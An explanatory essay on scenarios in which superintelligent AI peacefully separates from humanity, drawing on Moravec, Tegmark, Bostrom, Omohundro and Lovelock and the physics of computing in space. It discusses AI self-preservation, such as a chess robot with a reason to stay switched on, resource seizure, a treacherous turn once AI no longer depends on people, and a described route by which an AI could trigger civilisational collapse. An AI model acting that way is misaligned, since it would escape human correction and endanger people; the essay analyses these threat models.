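# Scenarios in which advanced AI peacefully parts from humanity

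## What a peaceful separation would be

Much of the debate about the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers who take the prospect seriously usually expect such machines either to serve people and make them very rich, or to escape human control and kill everyone. A smaller body of fiction, philosophy and economics describes a third outcome, in which the machines part from humanity, neither working for people nor attacking them.

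A peaceful separation is an outcome in which AI systems run their own affairs apart from humans, and humans survive with a habitable Earth. An AI that used up the oceans before moving to the asteroid belt would not qualify, because Earth would no longer be habitable. Nor would an AI that kept the planet green but ran every government, because it would still be involved in human affairs. The definition doesn't require that the AI have goodwill toward humans, that it ever helped them, or that they prosper.

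Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares strongly disagree with this idea. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and its online *Resources for Chapter 5* lists "Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions the book answers. On the same site, they predict in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the AI will most likely consume the Earth for resources while pursuing something else, and that humanity will die in the process. Their forecast doesn't require the AI to dislike anyone. The dispute over separation is mostly about what a machine would want and what it would find useful.

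### Departure, withdrawal and parallel settlement

In a departure, the AI moves its activity away from Earth. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) suggests Mars as a possible site, where a machine industry would at first import precision parts from Earth and later make its own. In a withdrawal, the AI stops dealing with people, wherever its hardware is, as the talking operating systems do in the film *Her*. In a parallel settlement, humans and AI hold different territories or resources, on Earth or beyond it. One example is the "libertarian utopia", one of twelve futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises it as a future where humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running on computers) and superintelligences live together in peace because of property rights.

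One form of separation can occur without the others. An AI that no longer answers anybody may still run on data centres that draw power from the same grid as hospitals, so withdrawal does not by itself reduce competition for physical resources. An AI that has moved its factories to orbit may still trade with Earth every day. A parallel settlement needs a boundary that both sides respect, and neither distance nor silence provides one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists the rights of digital beings and the allocation of newly valuable resources in space as unsolved problems, separate from the danger of an AI takeover.

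They can also occur together. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a forum post that was online by March 2025, presents "complete separation" as a third possibility beside extinction and utopia. In this scenario, superintelligent systems drift to orbital platforms, deep-ocean installations and asteroids. The human economy turns back towards crafts, care work and farming, dealings between the two become rare, and people eventually feel as if superintelligence had never happened. The two separate because their tastes diverge, and the machines come to need things that people have no use for. The post gives these things deliberately silly names, such as "hyperwaffles", because it holds that no human could understand the real ones. This makes the explanation hard to assess, since the machines' unknown needs could include iron, water or sunlight, an objection that readers raised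 in the comments.

### Service, rule and destruction

None of Tegmark's twelve futures has the AI leaving, but several of them resemble a separation closely enough to cause confusion.

The "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that people confine and use to produce technology and wealth. Even if it did all its work on the far side of the Moon and spoke only to its operators, it would still be serving people, so it would not have separated from them. The "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of being in charge, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It has not separated either, because it works for human happiness instead of running affairs of its own, though to people it would look as if it had withdrawn.

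Separation differs from AI rule, in which an AI may have its own purposes and still keep people alive. Tegmark's versions of rule include a "benevolent dictator", whose strict rules most people accept, and a "zookeeper", which keeps some humans in conditions they lament. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses standard economic reasoning to describe a stronger, misaligned AI that takes some of what people make but not all of it. Humans survive there because their output is valuable to the AI. This is nearly the opposite of separation, because the peace depends on the AI's continuing interest in people.

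Separation is hard to distinguish from rule if the AI stops people from building another superintelligence. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" does this but otherwise interferes with humanity as little as it can. A departed AI might want the same thing, since a second superintelligence would be a rival. A reader raised this point about *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, and its author replied that the first AI would have cause to interfere only if people tried to build new ones to serve their own economy. So a separation may come with one standing prohibition. The difference between this and rule is a matter of degree, and the definition does not specify how much inspection and enforcement the prohibition could involve before the arrangement counted as rule.

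In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans by whether anybody meant to kill and, if so, whether the intention lay with states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The cases in which nobody meant to kill matter here. An AI could have no quarrel with humanity, pursue only its own projects, and kill everyone as a side effect. That future might be indistinguishable from a peaceful separation in its early stages.

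### Alignment, indifference and instrumental convergence

Alignment is the match between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its makers intended it to have. A misaligned AI has different goals, but they need not be malicious. For example, a company might try to build a research assistant and instead get a machine whose only goal is to explore Saturn. Unless someone builds an AI in order to let it go, a separation starts with a misaligned AI, and the hope is that its unintended goals can be met without displacing people.

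High intelligence might not keep an AI from seizing resources. The standard reason for thinking so is the orthogonality thesis, set out by Bostrom (2012) in *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could have that skill in the highest degree and want only more decimals of pi. Bostrom allowed that someone might deliberately build a superintelligence with traits people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, humility and a lack of interest in possessions, but these traits do not arrive automatically with the ability to plan. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open how often any real method of building AI would produce each of them.

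An indifferent AI has no preference about what happens to humans or the places they live. A kind AI has a reason to spare the Earth, and a hostile AI has a reason to do harm, even when this hinders its other goals. An indifferent AI has neither reason, so its treatment of people depends entirely on its other goals and what gets in their way. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, which appears in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you consist of atoms it can use for something else. People who imagine a superintelligence "losing interest" in humanity often confuse a lack of interest in human company with a lack of interest in the land, metal and sunlight that humans depend on. Only the second would protect anyone. In a formal model built by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, powerful agents do not leave humans alone unless they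 value the state of the regions where humans live, according to *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Indifference becomes dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include protecting oneself, guarding one's goals against alteration and acquiring resources. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death. Bostrom restated the idea without the word "drive", observing that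 nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims find it useful to do so. He also argued that once self-replicating probes exist, a single successful launch could begin the settlement of much of the observable universe. Expansion is therefore useful even to an agent that cares only about a small region around its home planet, because it can spend the surplus on computers and defences for that region. But the expansion he described starts at the home planet and proceeds in all directions. This reasoning gives an AI a strong reason to go to space, but nothing in it so far would lead the AI to leave the Earth unused.

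### Five questions

Any scenario of peaceful separation has to answer these questions, and a scenario can be convincing on one of them and have nothing to offer on the next:

1. What does the AI want?
2. What does it still need from Earth?
3. What prevents conflict while it depends on people?
4. What prevents conflict afterwards?
5. What do humans have left?

Questions about a peaceful separation are mostly about cause and prediction, which is also where people who argue about AI tend to disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. The optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and much less over values.

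In the first question, "want" refers to the goals that guide an AI's choices and implies nothing about feelings. Bostrom listed three grounds for predicting a superintelligence's goals: its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it inherited human motives because someone copied it from a human mind, or the goal is a means that nearly any agent would find useful. This list is helpful for checking stories in which the machine grows tired of people. Boredom is useful for few goals, so it would have to come from the designers or from a human original, and the storyteller should explain how.

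What the AI needs from Earth changes over time. Potapov expects an early machine industry in space to rely on Earth for specialised tools and spare parts, and a later one to rely on it for less and less. Material is abundant elsewhere, but a reader of *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* pointed out that, for anyone starting from Earth, the resources of space are harder to get than those of Earth. An AI may therefore need the planet a great deal in its first decade, even if it eventually has no use for it.

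The third question concerns that first period. While the AI depends on people, they can switch it off or cut its supplies, which gives it a motive to cooperate but also a motive to remove the threat. People who expect an attack have a motive to act first. Another reader of the same post asked why humans would survive this stage at all, since an immature superintelligence might block out the Sun for "a year or ten" to gain the computing power with which it later learns to do without the Earth. The reply conceded that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that separation described only the end state. This is a large concession, because people who die during the transition would not benefit from a stable end state.

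Once the AI can manage alone, its dependence on humans no longer restrains it, and the fourth question is what replaces that restraint. Bostrom warned that an AI bent on calculating pi might cooperate with humanity for as long as this yielded more decimals, and would turn on humanity as soon as destruction yielded more. A peaceful scenario therefore needs some restraint that survives the change in power. The AI might value human life or the places where people live. It might stand to lose more than it would gain by taking the Earth. Or the two sides might have struck a bargain, in which case they face a commitment problem, where a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Bostrom noted that an agent could possibly get around this by making it a final goal to honour its earlier commitments and letting others verify that it has this goal.

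AI that does some good for people may still not do enough for them to survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) mathematically models two populations, human and artificial, in which some AI activity benefits people and the rest, which the AI directs to its own ends, harms them. The AI population settles on whatever beneficial share, f*, makes it grow fastest. Humans need some minimum share, f_req, to survive in the long run, and nothing in the AI's growth guarantees that f* reaches it. If f* is smaller than f_req and the AI population can also outgrow the human one, humans eventually decline. The harm depends on people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. A believer in separation would reply that machines far enough away could multiply without exposing anyone on Earth to their activity. Whether distance would prevent exposure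 is a physical question, and the answer is not obvious when both populations use the same Sun.

How much a separation would leave humans depends partly on what one values. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, even if people remain alive and prosperous. By that standard, an entirely peaceful separation could still be an existential catastrophe if the machines took the rest of the universe and people kept one planet, with no influence beyond it. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a milder view of life beside a superintelligence. It compares the superintelligence to physics, which governs everything people do without coercing their will. Weaker minds could likewise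 keep their own decisions and values in a world shaped by a stronger mind. The analogy holds only while the stronger mind shows restraint, because it could change its plans, whereas the laws of physics are fixed.

The reader who worried about the Sun also concluded that if the best available superintelligence is one that leaves and then forbids a successor, humanity gains little or nothing from building it and would do better not to. The writer of the post agreed, but added that somebody would almost certainly build one by accident.

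The scenarios go back half a century. Stanisław Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* came out in 1988 and his *Robot* in 1999, followed by Spike Jonze's *Her* in 2013 and James Lovelock's *Novacene* in 2019. More recent contributions are mostly arguments: *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* in 2024, the forum post on the separation equilibrium and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, and Potapov's paper in June 2026.

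## Machines that move to space: Moravec, Tipler and the physical case

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the most detailed account of machines leaving Earth, and he worked out the physics long before he addressed the politics. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, pointed out that people survive off Earth only inside heavy machinery that reproduces Earth's conditions, whereas small probes were already crossing the Solar System without such protection. Apollo had put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, and Viking had landed machines on Mars for one billion. He expected solar-powered robot factories in the asteroids to mine ore and build more robots, and their numbers to grow as long as they reproduced faster than they wore out. Once the machines no longer needed people, they would spread into the universe and leave humanity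 behind.

This early version made no provision for those left behind. Neither, apparently, did his book *Mind Children* (1988). In the extracts from organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, machines that can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves carry human culture forward without human biology, and the human race gives way to them. Moravec set out a plan for looking after people at length in his essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) and included it in *Robot* (1999). In his synopsis of the later book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he proposed that "tame" superintelligences could protect and support people "for a while", though he thought the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

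### A pension for everyone

Moravec expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. Companies would automate from the shop floor up to management, until people owned them in name only, according to *Robots* (1999), an account of his book in The Futurist.

This creates a problem with money. Today a hairdresser can buy food because some of her customers work in farming and manufacturing and spend their wages on haircuts. Robots don't buy haircuts, so if they did all the farming and manufacturing, money would flow into the automated companies and little would flow back out. At the extreme, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Moravec's remedy was to tax the companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. His precedent was the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do the work he expected robots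 to do and most citizens seem content. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, doubted much of *Robot* but found its account of the first automated factories far more interesting than the later speculation, and agreed that most workers could become unemployable within Moravec's forty years.

Humans would have two ways to stop the companies from keeping the money. Only humans would vote, and they would use the vote mainly to protect their pensions. They would also control what the companies wanted. In Moravec's design, powerful reasoning modules plan a company's actions, but much simpler modules determine which outcomes it prefers. Voters dictate the contents of these simpler modules, and Moravec suggested including the whole of corporate law, with its human rights and anti-trust provisions. A company built this way would not want to cheat, but it might interpret the law creatively, so people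 would need to tune it for a while to make it follow the intended spirit. "Police" clauses would lead lawful companies to cut off or attack a rogue company, and anti-trust clauses would make overgrown companies split up.

Competition would also limit how much people could demand. Moravec imagined that humanity would scatter into small self-governing "tribes", each taxing the companies on its territory. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away and lose its income.

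### The Exes

The companies first move into space for ordinary business reasons. Large, dangerous facilities on Earth attract high taxes, but a company needs massive research projects to keep its jaded human customers interested. So it sends a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where robots turn local material into a laboratory of almost any size. The laboratory radios product designs home and receives market feedback. These machines still work for people, so they haven't separated from humanity.

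In Moravec's scenario, separation begins when a parent company fails, leaving its research division alone in space with no owner, customers or taxes. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

Moravec worried that humans could become wild too. A person who converted into a robot would be dangerous, he thought, because inbuilt corporate law would not bind someone who began as a human. He thought a ban would drive the conversions underground, while complete freedom might let transformed people trample the planet. As a compromise, he proposed letting people improve their bodies and minds on Earth within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, including police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive total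 freedom in space and enough money for a comfortable homestead there. Analog's 1999 review of *Robot* said some people would do this because they were bored with being idle.

Moravec called both groups "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans. They would redesign themselves at will, trade inventions, merge, divide and sometimes destroy one another. In the book's version, according to Booklist (1998), they leave behind an Earth preserved as a nature refuge. The scenario is then a full departure, with the machines gone and humans living comfortably on Earth.

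### What protects Earth, and for how long

Moravec's scheme relies partly on law. Voters set the taxes, decide which facilities are too dangerous for Earth, perhaps put the Moon off limits, and write the terms of exile. On Earth, Moravec's companies obey these laws because engineers built obedience into the machines' preferences. Humans therefore never have to overpower a superintelligence, but the scheme depends entirely on alignment, which Moravec treated as a matter of careful tuning. When Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair failures of the first, and that the system still looked unstable, Moravec replied, "It is unstable." He added that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

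Both supports weaken in space. Ex-humans never had inbuilt laws. Ex-companies start with them but rarely meet situations where they apply, and the laws fade as the machines redesign themselves without human voters. Moravec expected reputation to take their place. A superintelligence could remember its dealings with billions of others, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. He also thought each Ex would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, and that ex-companies would keep much of corporate law in theirs.

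Reputation gives Exes a good reason to treat one another decently, but a much weaker reason to treat pensioners decently. The Exes trade in discoveries and skills, and people on Earth have nothing of that kind to offer, so an Ex that took something from Earth would suffer only if the other Exes objected. In Moravec's description of the frontier, a being that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", its matter and energy reorganised for someone else's goals. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before becoming Exes.

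His remaining safeguard was to extend the police clauses into a planetary defence, with Earth's tame companies as the defenders. But he also said the space economy would develop faster than Earth's because it was freer and more competitive. The defence would therefore weaken every year relative to the threat.

Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would eventually be tempted to use Earth for their own purposes, and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He expected a swift and painless takeover, after which the machines would recreate humanity in simulation out of interest in their own origins. An extract from his draft of the later book, printed with Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, describes an expanding region of computation that memorises everything it consumes, including whole biospheres, whose inhabitants carry on as simulations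 without noticing. This did not trouble him, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. But a peaceful separation requires living humans and a habitable planet, so Moravec's scenario is one only until the takeover.

### Tipler, Schmidhuber and Stock

Later writers have kept the idea that space will attract machines but dropped most of Moravec's institutions. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that AIs will have the whole universe to expand into, so they will leave Earth "and never look back". He compared this to humanity's departure from the East African Rift Valley, where he thought nobody wanted to return. In his view, people who wished to join the machines could become "downloads", his word for uploads, and eventually everyone would have to, because Earth is doomed in the long run.

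The analogy weakens his case. Humans spread across the world without having to give up Africa, and Kenya and Ethiopia, which the rift runs through, now have well over 150 million people between them. If AIs expand as people did, they will spread into space and also stay on Earth.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has made a similar case in talks and articles. He argues that space is hostile to people but suits robots designed for it, and that Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects some curious AIs to remain fascinated by life, at least until they understand it, but most to be more interested in what they can do in space. The sunlight figure is correct, but it shows only that Earth has little to offer compared with space. AIs might still take what Earth has because it is close at hand, as people do with small gains.

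In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock writes that AI does best in a cold vacuum, "abhors water" and would prefer space. Humans live in a thin, wet layer on the surface of one planet, and he sees no reason for machines to compete with them for it. He thinks Earth offers an AI almost nothing except people and the materials they extract.

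Water ruins circuits, but the industry that makes and runs AI also needs it, since many data centres evaporate water to carry off heat and chip factories use large amounts of very pure water. Stock also understates his exception, because the materials people extract and the factories that turn them into chips are all an early AI has. The same extract describes how an AI that wanted to be rid of humanity could spend a century making itself indispensable, switch itself off everywhere at once, wait for civilisation to collapse and then restart. Stock doesn't expect this. He argues that an AI would have little motive for it, and the physical case for space is meant to explain why.

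### What space offers a machine

Sunlight is the clearest attraction of space. Above the atmosphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel that always faces the Sun constantly receives about 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²). In a sunny desert, the average over nights and seasons is closer to 250 W/m². The gain depends on where the machines go. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth's. In the middle of the asteroid belt, where Moravec's miners would have plenty of ore, it falls to about 190 W/m², roughly what an average patch of ground on Earth gets.

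Materials are more complicated. Asteroids hold metals, rock and ice, and a machine can lift things off a small one with almost no energy. Getting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, or about 17 kilowatt-hours, and from the Moon less than a twentieth of that. A factory in space could therefore get materials more easily from an asteroid than from Earth. But the entire asteroid belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass, and Earth has about 2,500 times the mass of the belt. To turn ore into processors, an independent colony would also need the whole chain of purifying, etching and testing that many countries now share.

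Radiation is a bigger problem than early optimists assumed. Moravec cited the survival of space probes as evidence, but probes usually carry slow, radiation-hardened processors. The chips that run AI pack far more circuitry into a small area, and fast particles can flip stored bits or slowly damage the material. Radiation doesn't look like a permanent obstacle, because shielding, error correction and spare copies all help, though they add mass and use computing power.

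Repair may matter more. Moravec's remark about reproduction and wear gives the condition for a colony to grow. If machines reproduce at rate *r* and wear out at rate *w*, their number *N* changes according to

d*N*/d*t* = (*r* − *w*)*N*

A colony that can build its own mass in a year, with machines that last five years on average, has *r* = 1 and *w* = 0.2 per year, so it grows by a factor of about 2.2 each year. If the machines last only nine months, *w* exceeds *r* and the colony dies out unless someone sends more machines. An AI still depends on Earth if it leaves before it can keep *r* above *w* without deliveries.

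Signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a quarter to half an hour to reach the middle of the asteroid belt. A colony that far away must run itself, so the laboratory in Moravec's scenario would have been largely unsupervised even before its parent company went bankrupt. Moravec also imagined a mind on a computer thinking a thousand times faster than a person, for which half an hour of waiting would be about three weeks of thought. A fast AI therefore has a reason to keep its hardware close together, wherever it settles.

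### The heat limit

Nearly all the power that a computer draws ends up as heat. On Earth, air and water carry it away. In space, a machine can lose its heat only by radiating it, because a vacuum insulates, so Stock's "cold vacuum" is not a natural refrigerator. An ideal radiator at 300 kelvin (K), or 27 °C, gives off about 460 watts from each square metre of each side. A data centre that draws a gigawatt would need a little over a square kilometre of two-sided radiator and about three square kilometres of solar panels. Doubling the computing would double the area of both.

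On Earth it does not scale, because the heat has to leave through the one surface that everybody lives on. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight, and on the simplest reckoning it absorbs all of this and radiates the same amount back to space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so for small changes

Δ*T* ≈ (*T*/4) × (Δ*P*/*P*)

where *P* is the power the planet radiates and *T* is its surface temperature, about 288 K. Suppose machines add 1% to *P*, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ W, from nuclear reactors or from power beamed down from orbit. Then Δ*T* is 288/4 × 0.01, which is about 0.7 K.

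The real figure would be higher. Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight, so the added heat is a larger fraction of what the planet absorbs. Melting ice and more water vapour in the air would also amplify the warming. The extra heat averages 3.3 W/m² over the whole surface, not far below the 3.9 or so that climate scientists use for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The eventual warming would probably be about 2.5 K.

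Humanity now uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ W, roughly a ninetieth of that 1%. Ninetyfold growth takes fewer than seven doublings, so a self-reproducing industry that doubled every year would reach that level in under seven years. Fuel would not run out first, because the deuterium in the oceans, the usual candidate for fusion fuel, could supply 1.7 × 10¹⁵ W for something like 300 million years. The same deuterium could match the Sun's whole output for only about half a day, so an AI that needed energy on that scale would have to get it from the Sun. If it then computed on Earth with 1% of the Sun's output, it would release over twenty million times as much power as Earth gets in sunlight, and the planet would end up hotter than the surface of the Sun.

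So very large computation has to leave Earth, whatever the AI wants. This is the strongest part of the physical case. Its weakness is that machines can tolerate much more heat than people can. An extra 10% of heat would warm the planet by about 7 K by a simple calculation, and considerably more in practice, which would be catastrophic for farming. Processors commonly run at 60 or 70 °C, and a data centre could cope with the warmer air by installing bigger coolers. An indifferent AI might therefore keep building on Earth long after the planet had become unbearable for humans.

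An AI on Earth could avoid adding much heat by running only on sunlight that already reaches the ground, but its panels would then compete with crops and forests for land.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun testing a small version of the idea. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI that draws about 700 watts at full load. The same month Google announced Project Suncatcher, a design for clusters of solar-powered satellites that would carry Google's AI chips and communicate by laser, with two prototypes due by early 2027. Google also tested one of its chips for radiation tolerance in a proton beam. The memory was the most sensitive part, and it showed irregularities only after nearly three times the dose that Google expected a shielded chip to receive in five years. This is encouraging for satellites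 with short working lives, but it is weaker evidence that machines could last for decades in deep space.

SpaceX has far larger ambitions. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, though the application doesn't show that they will be built or that anyone can afford them. If all of them flew and each drew 100 kilowatts, they would use 10¹¹ W in total, about a seventeen-thousandth of the heat that would warm Earth by 0.7 K. That is too little for the heat limit to explain why these companies are going into orbit. They want constant sunlight, and they want to avoid the delays of finding land and grid connections on the ground.

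People design the satellites, launch them and sell the output, and a chip that fails in orbit generally stays broken. These projects therefore don't separate AI from humanity, but every improvement in power, cooling and reliability reduces what an AI would eventually need from Earth.

### Earth and space together

The main objection to Moravec's successors is that an expanding AI could use the Earth and go to the stars at the same time. Critics who make this objection accept most of the physics, including that space has more energy, more room and better cooling. But they argue that the AI would begin with the Earth, because the nearest matter is the easiest to use and the mines, power stations, ports and chip factories are already here.

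As a rough calculation, suppose an AI's industry on Earth uses as much power as humanity does today, its colony in space uses a millionth as much, and both double every year. The industry on Earth reaches the 1% heat mark in less than seven years. The colony is then drawing under two gigawatts and needs another twenty years to reach the power use that Earth's industry has by then. These doubling times are invented, and a colony might grow faster with better sunlight or much more slowly without a supply chain. But Earth's industry starts so far ahead that it would be hard for the colony to catch up before industry on Earth could damage the planet. An AI that left Earth alone during those years would be giving up most of its early growth.

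An AI might have reasons to leave peacefully. Leaving early could be safer than staying within reach of people who can cut the power, and an AI that cared even slightly about humans might accept a delay of twenty years. These reasons come from the AI's situation or values, not from the appeal of space. Leaving also would not remove every danger to Earth, since enough solar collectors around the Sun would block Earth's sunlight.

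Once most of the machines' industry is in space, gravity offers Earth some protection, because asteroids are a better source of material than rock hauled up from the ground. That lasts until the easy asteroids run out. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec expected that as the machines grew, less of their territory would be undeveloped frontier, and success would depend more on making better use of matter already within reach. For machines that had filled the Solar System, Earth would be a large supply of matter that nobody was using efficiently. The 17 kilowatt-hours needed to lift each kilogram out of Earth's gravity would not be much of an obstacle. In the 1970s Moravec worked out the mathematics for a new kind of skyhook, a structure for lifting cargo off a planet without rockets, and Blair records that Arthur C. Clarke cited him for it in *The Fountains of Paradise*.

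## Lovelock's Novacene: machines that need a cool planet

Moravec and his successors expected machines to leave Earth because space suits them better. James Lovelock, the British chemist and inventor best known for Gaia theory, expected them to stay, at least at first. His book *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence*, published in 2019 when he was 99, argues that intelligent machines will need a cool planet as much as people do and will rely on living things to keep it cool. The peace he describes therefore begins with people and machines sharing a need to keep Earth cool.

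### The argument

Gaia theory, which Lovelock developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis, holds that Earth's living things form a single system with its rocks, oceans and air, and that this system keeps conditions fit for life. The main example is carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Volcanoes add it to the air, and plants and plankton help remove it. Some of it ends up as chalk and limestone, which consist largely of the shells of sea creatures.

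In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built a computer model called Daisyworld to show that this kind of regulation needs no foresight. Their imaginary planet has a slowly brightening sun and two species, black daisies and white daisies. Its temperature *T* follows from

σ*T*⁴ = *S*(1 − *A*)

where *S* is the average sunlight arriving on each square metre, *A* is the fraction the surface reflects, and σ is a physical constant. If *A* never changed, *T* would rise with *S*. But black daisies absorb light and do best in the cold, while white daisies reflect it and spread as the planet warms. *A* therefore rises along with *S*, and the temperature stays fairly steady until the sun is too bright even for a planet covered in white daisies.

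The real Sun is brightening too, currently by about 1% every hundred million years. *James Lovelock at 100 … from AlphaGo to Novacene* (Fisk, 2019) reprints an extract from the book in which Lovelock says organic life has several hundred million years left if no catastrophe intervenes.

Lovelock expected "cyborgs" to come next. He used the word for self-sufficient electronic beings that design and build themselves, not for the usual mixture of flesh and machine. He expected them to descend from programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and shogi. He thought they could think a million times faster than people in theory and about 10,000 times faster in practice, which is roughly how much faster he thought people are than plants. He used these numbers loosely. He wrote that a flight to Australia would feel to a cyborg like 3,000 years, which is close to right only at the million-fold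 speed. At 10,000 times human speed, a day in the air would feel like 27 years.

Lovelock then claimed that organic and electronic life on Earth have almost the same upper temperature limit, close to 50 °C. The cyborgs would therefore have to keep the planet well below that, and organic life already provides a way to do so. He concluded that they would want to keep people as collaborators and that a war between humans and machines was very unlikely.

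If Lovelock's argument works, people would not have to control the machines to be protected by them. Moravec's scheme needed engineers to build obedience into the machines and voters to maintain it. Lovelock's cyborgs obey no human rules, but they could protect people out of self-interest even if they were entirely indifferent to them.

But in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from the book, Lovelock writes only that the new beings will need people and the rest of the organic world to regulate the climate "initially at least". A few lines later he promises that "Gaia will keep the peace".

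### The later Novacene

Lovelock hoped for a "peaceful retirement" for people and other organic life during the first stage of the transition. But he expected cyborgs to regard people as people regard plants, and suggested that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans. This didn't seem to bother him. In Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock*, he recalled someone asking how a cyborg could be interested in a form of life 10,000 times slower than itself. He had wondered why, in that case, people go to see the plants at Kew Gardens.

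Eventually the cyborgs might remake the planet. Powell reported in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that they might replace green plants with silicon equivalents that generate electricity, and that trees might bear batteries instead of fruit. The oxygen level would plummet and the sky would turn brown. But the air holds enough oxygen to last perhaps millions of years after photosynthesis stops, so people would starve long before they suffocated, unless the cyborgs removed the oxygen themselves. They might want to, since oxygen would be, in Lovelock's words, "a nuisance" to them. In Fisk's extract, Lovelock writes that organic Gaia will probably die and that he doesn't imagine the cyborgs will grieve over the passing of humans.

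Much of the coverage leaves out the eventual death of organic life. The publisher, Penguin Random House, promises a partnership to save the Earth in its summary. The Economist's review, *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, is nearly as cheerful, though it mentions that people may become pets. In the scholarly review essay *Novacene*, Krzanowski (2021) describes the cyborgs as eventually ruling the Earth, and Powell warned that *Homo sapiens* could vanish. The extracts support both kinds of report, because the partnership comes first and organic life dies later.

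The reports also disagree about how long the Novacene would last. Powell's article gives it a billion years or so, until the Sun makes Earth unbearable even for cyborgs. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who edited the book, gives it about a century because cyborgs would change the world so fast. He adds that what comes afterwards need not be catastrophic for humans.

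Departure is at most an afterthought in Lovelock's scenario, and he was inconsistent about whether the cyborgs would ever leave. In Fisk's extract, Lovelock imagines them asking why they should stay on a planet with so much water and oxygen, and suggests they may move to Mars. In the *Science Focus* interview, he said they might eventually find somewhere more comfortable, but that nowhere in the Solar System would be better than Earth, and certainly not Mars. The only migration Powell mentions comes after the Sun has made Earth uninhabitable.

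The early collaboration isn't a peaceful separation either, because people and cyborgs are running the climate together. Nor is the end state, because Earth is no longer habitable for people. A peaceful separation might occur between these stages. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* quotes a passage in which electronic life is a second biosphere that coexists with the present one. This would be a parallel settlement on one planet, and it would last only as long as the cyborgs had some reason to keep the older biosphere.

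### Machines on a hotter Earth

The claim about a shared temperature limit seems wrong at first, because computer chips commonly run hotter than 50 °C and Lovelock himself thought electronic life could in theory withstand perhaps 200 °C.

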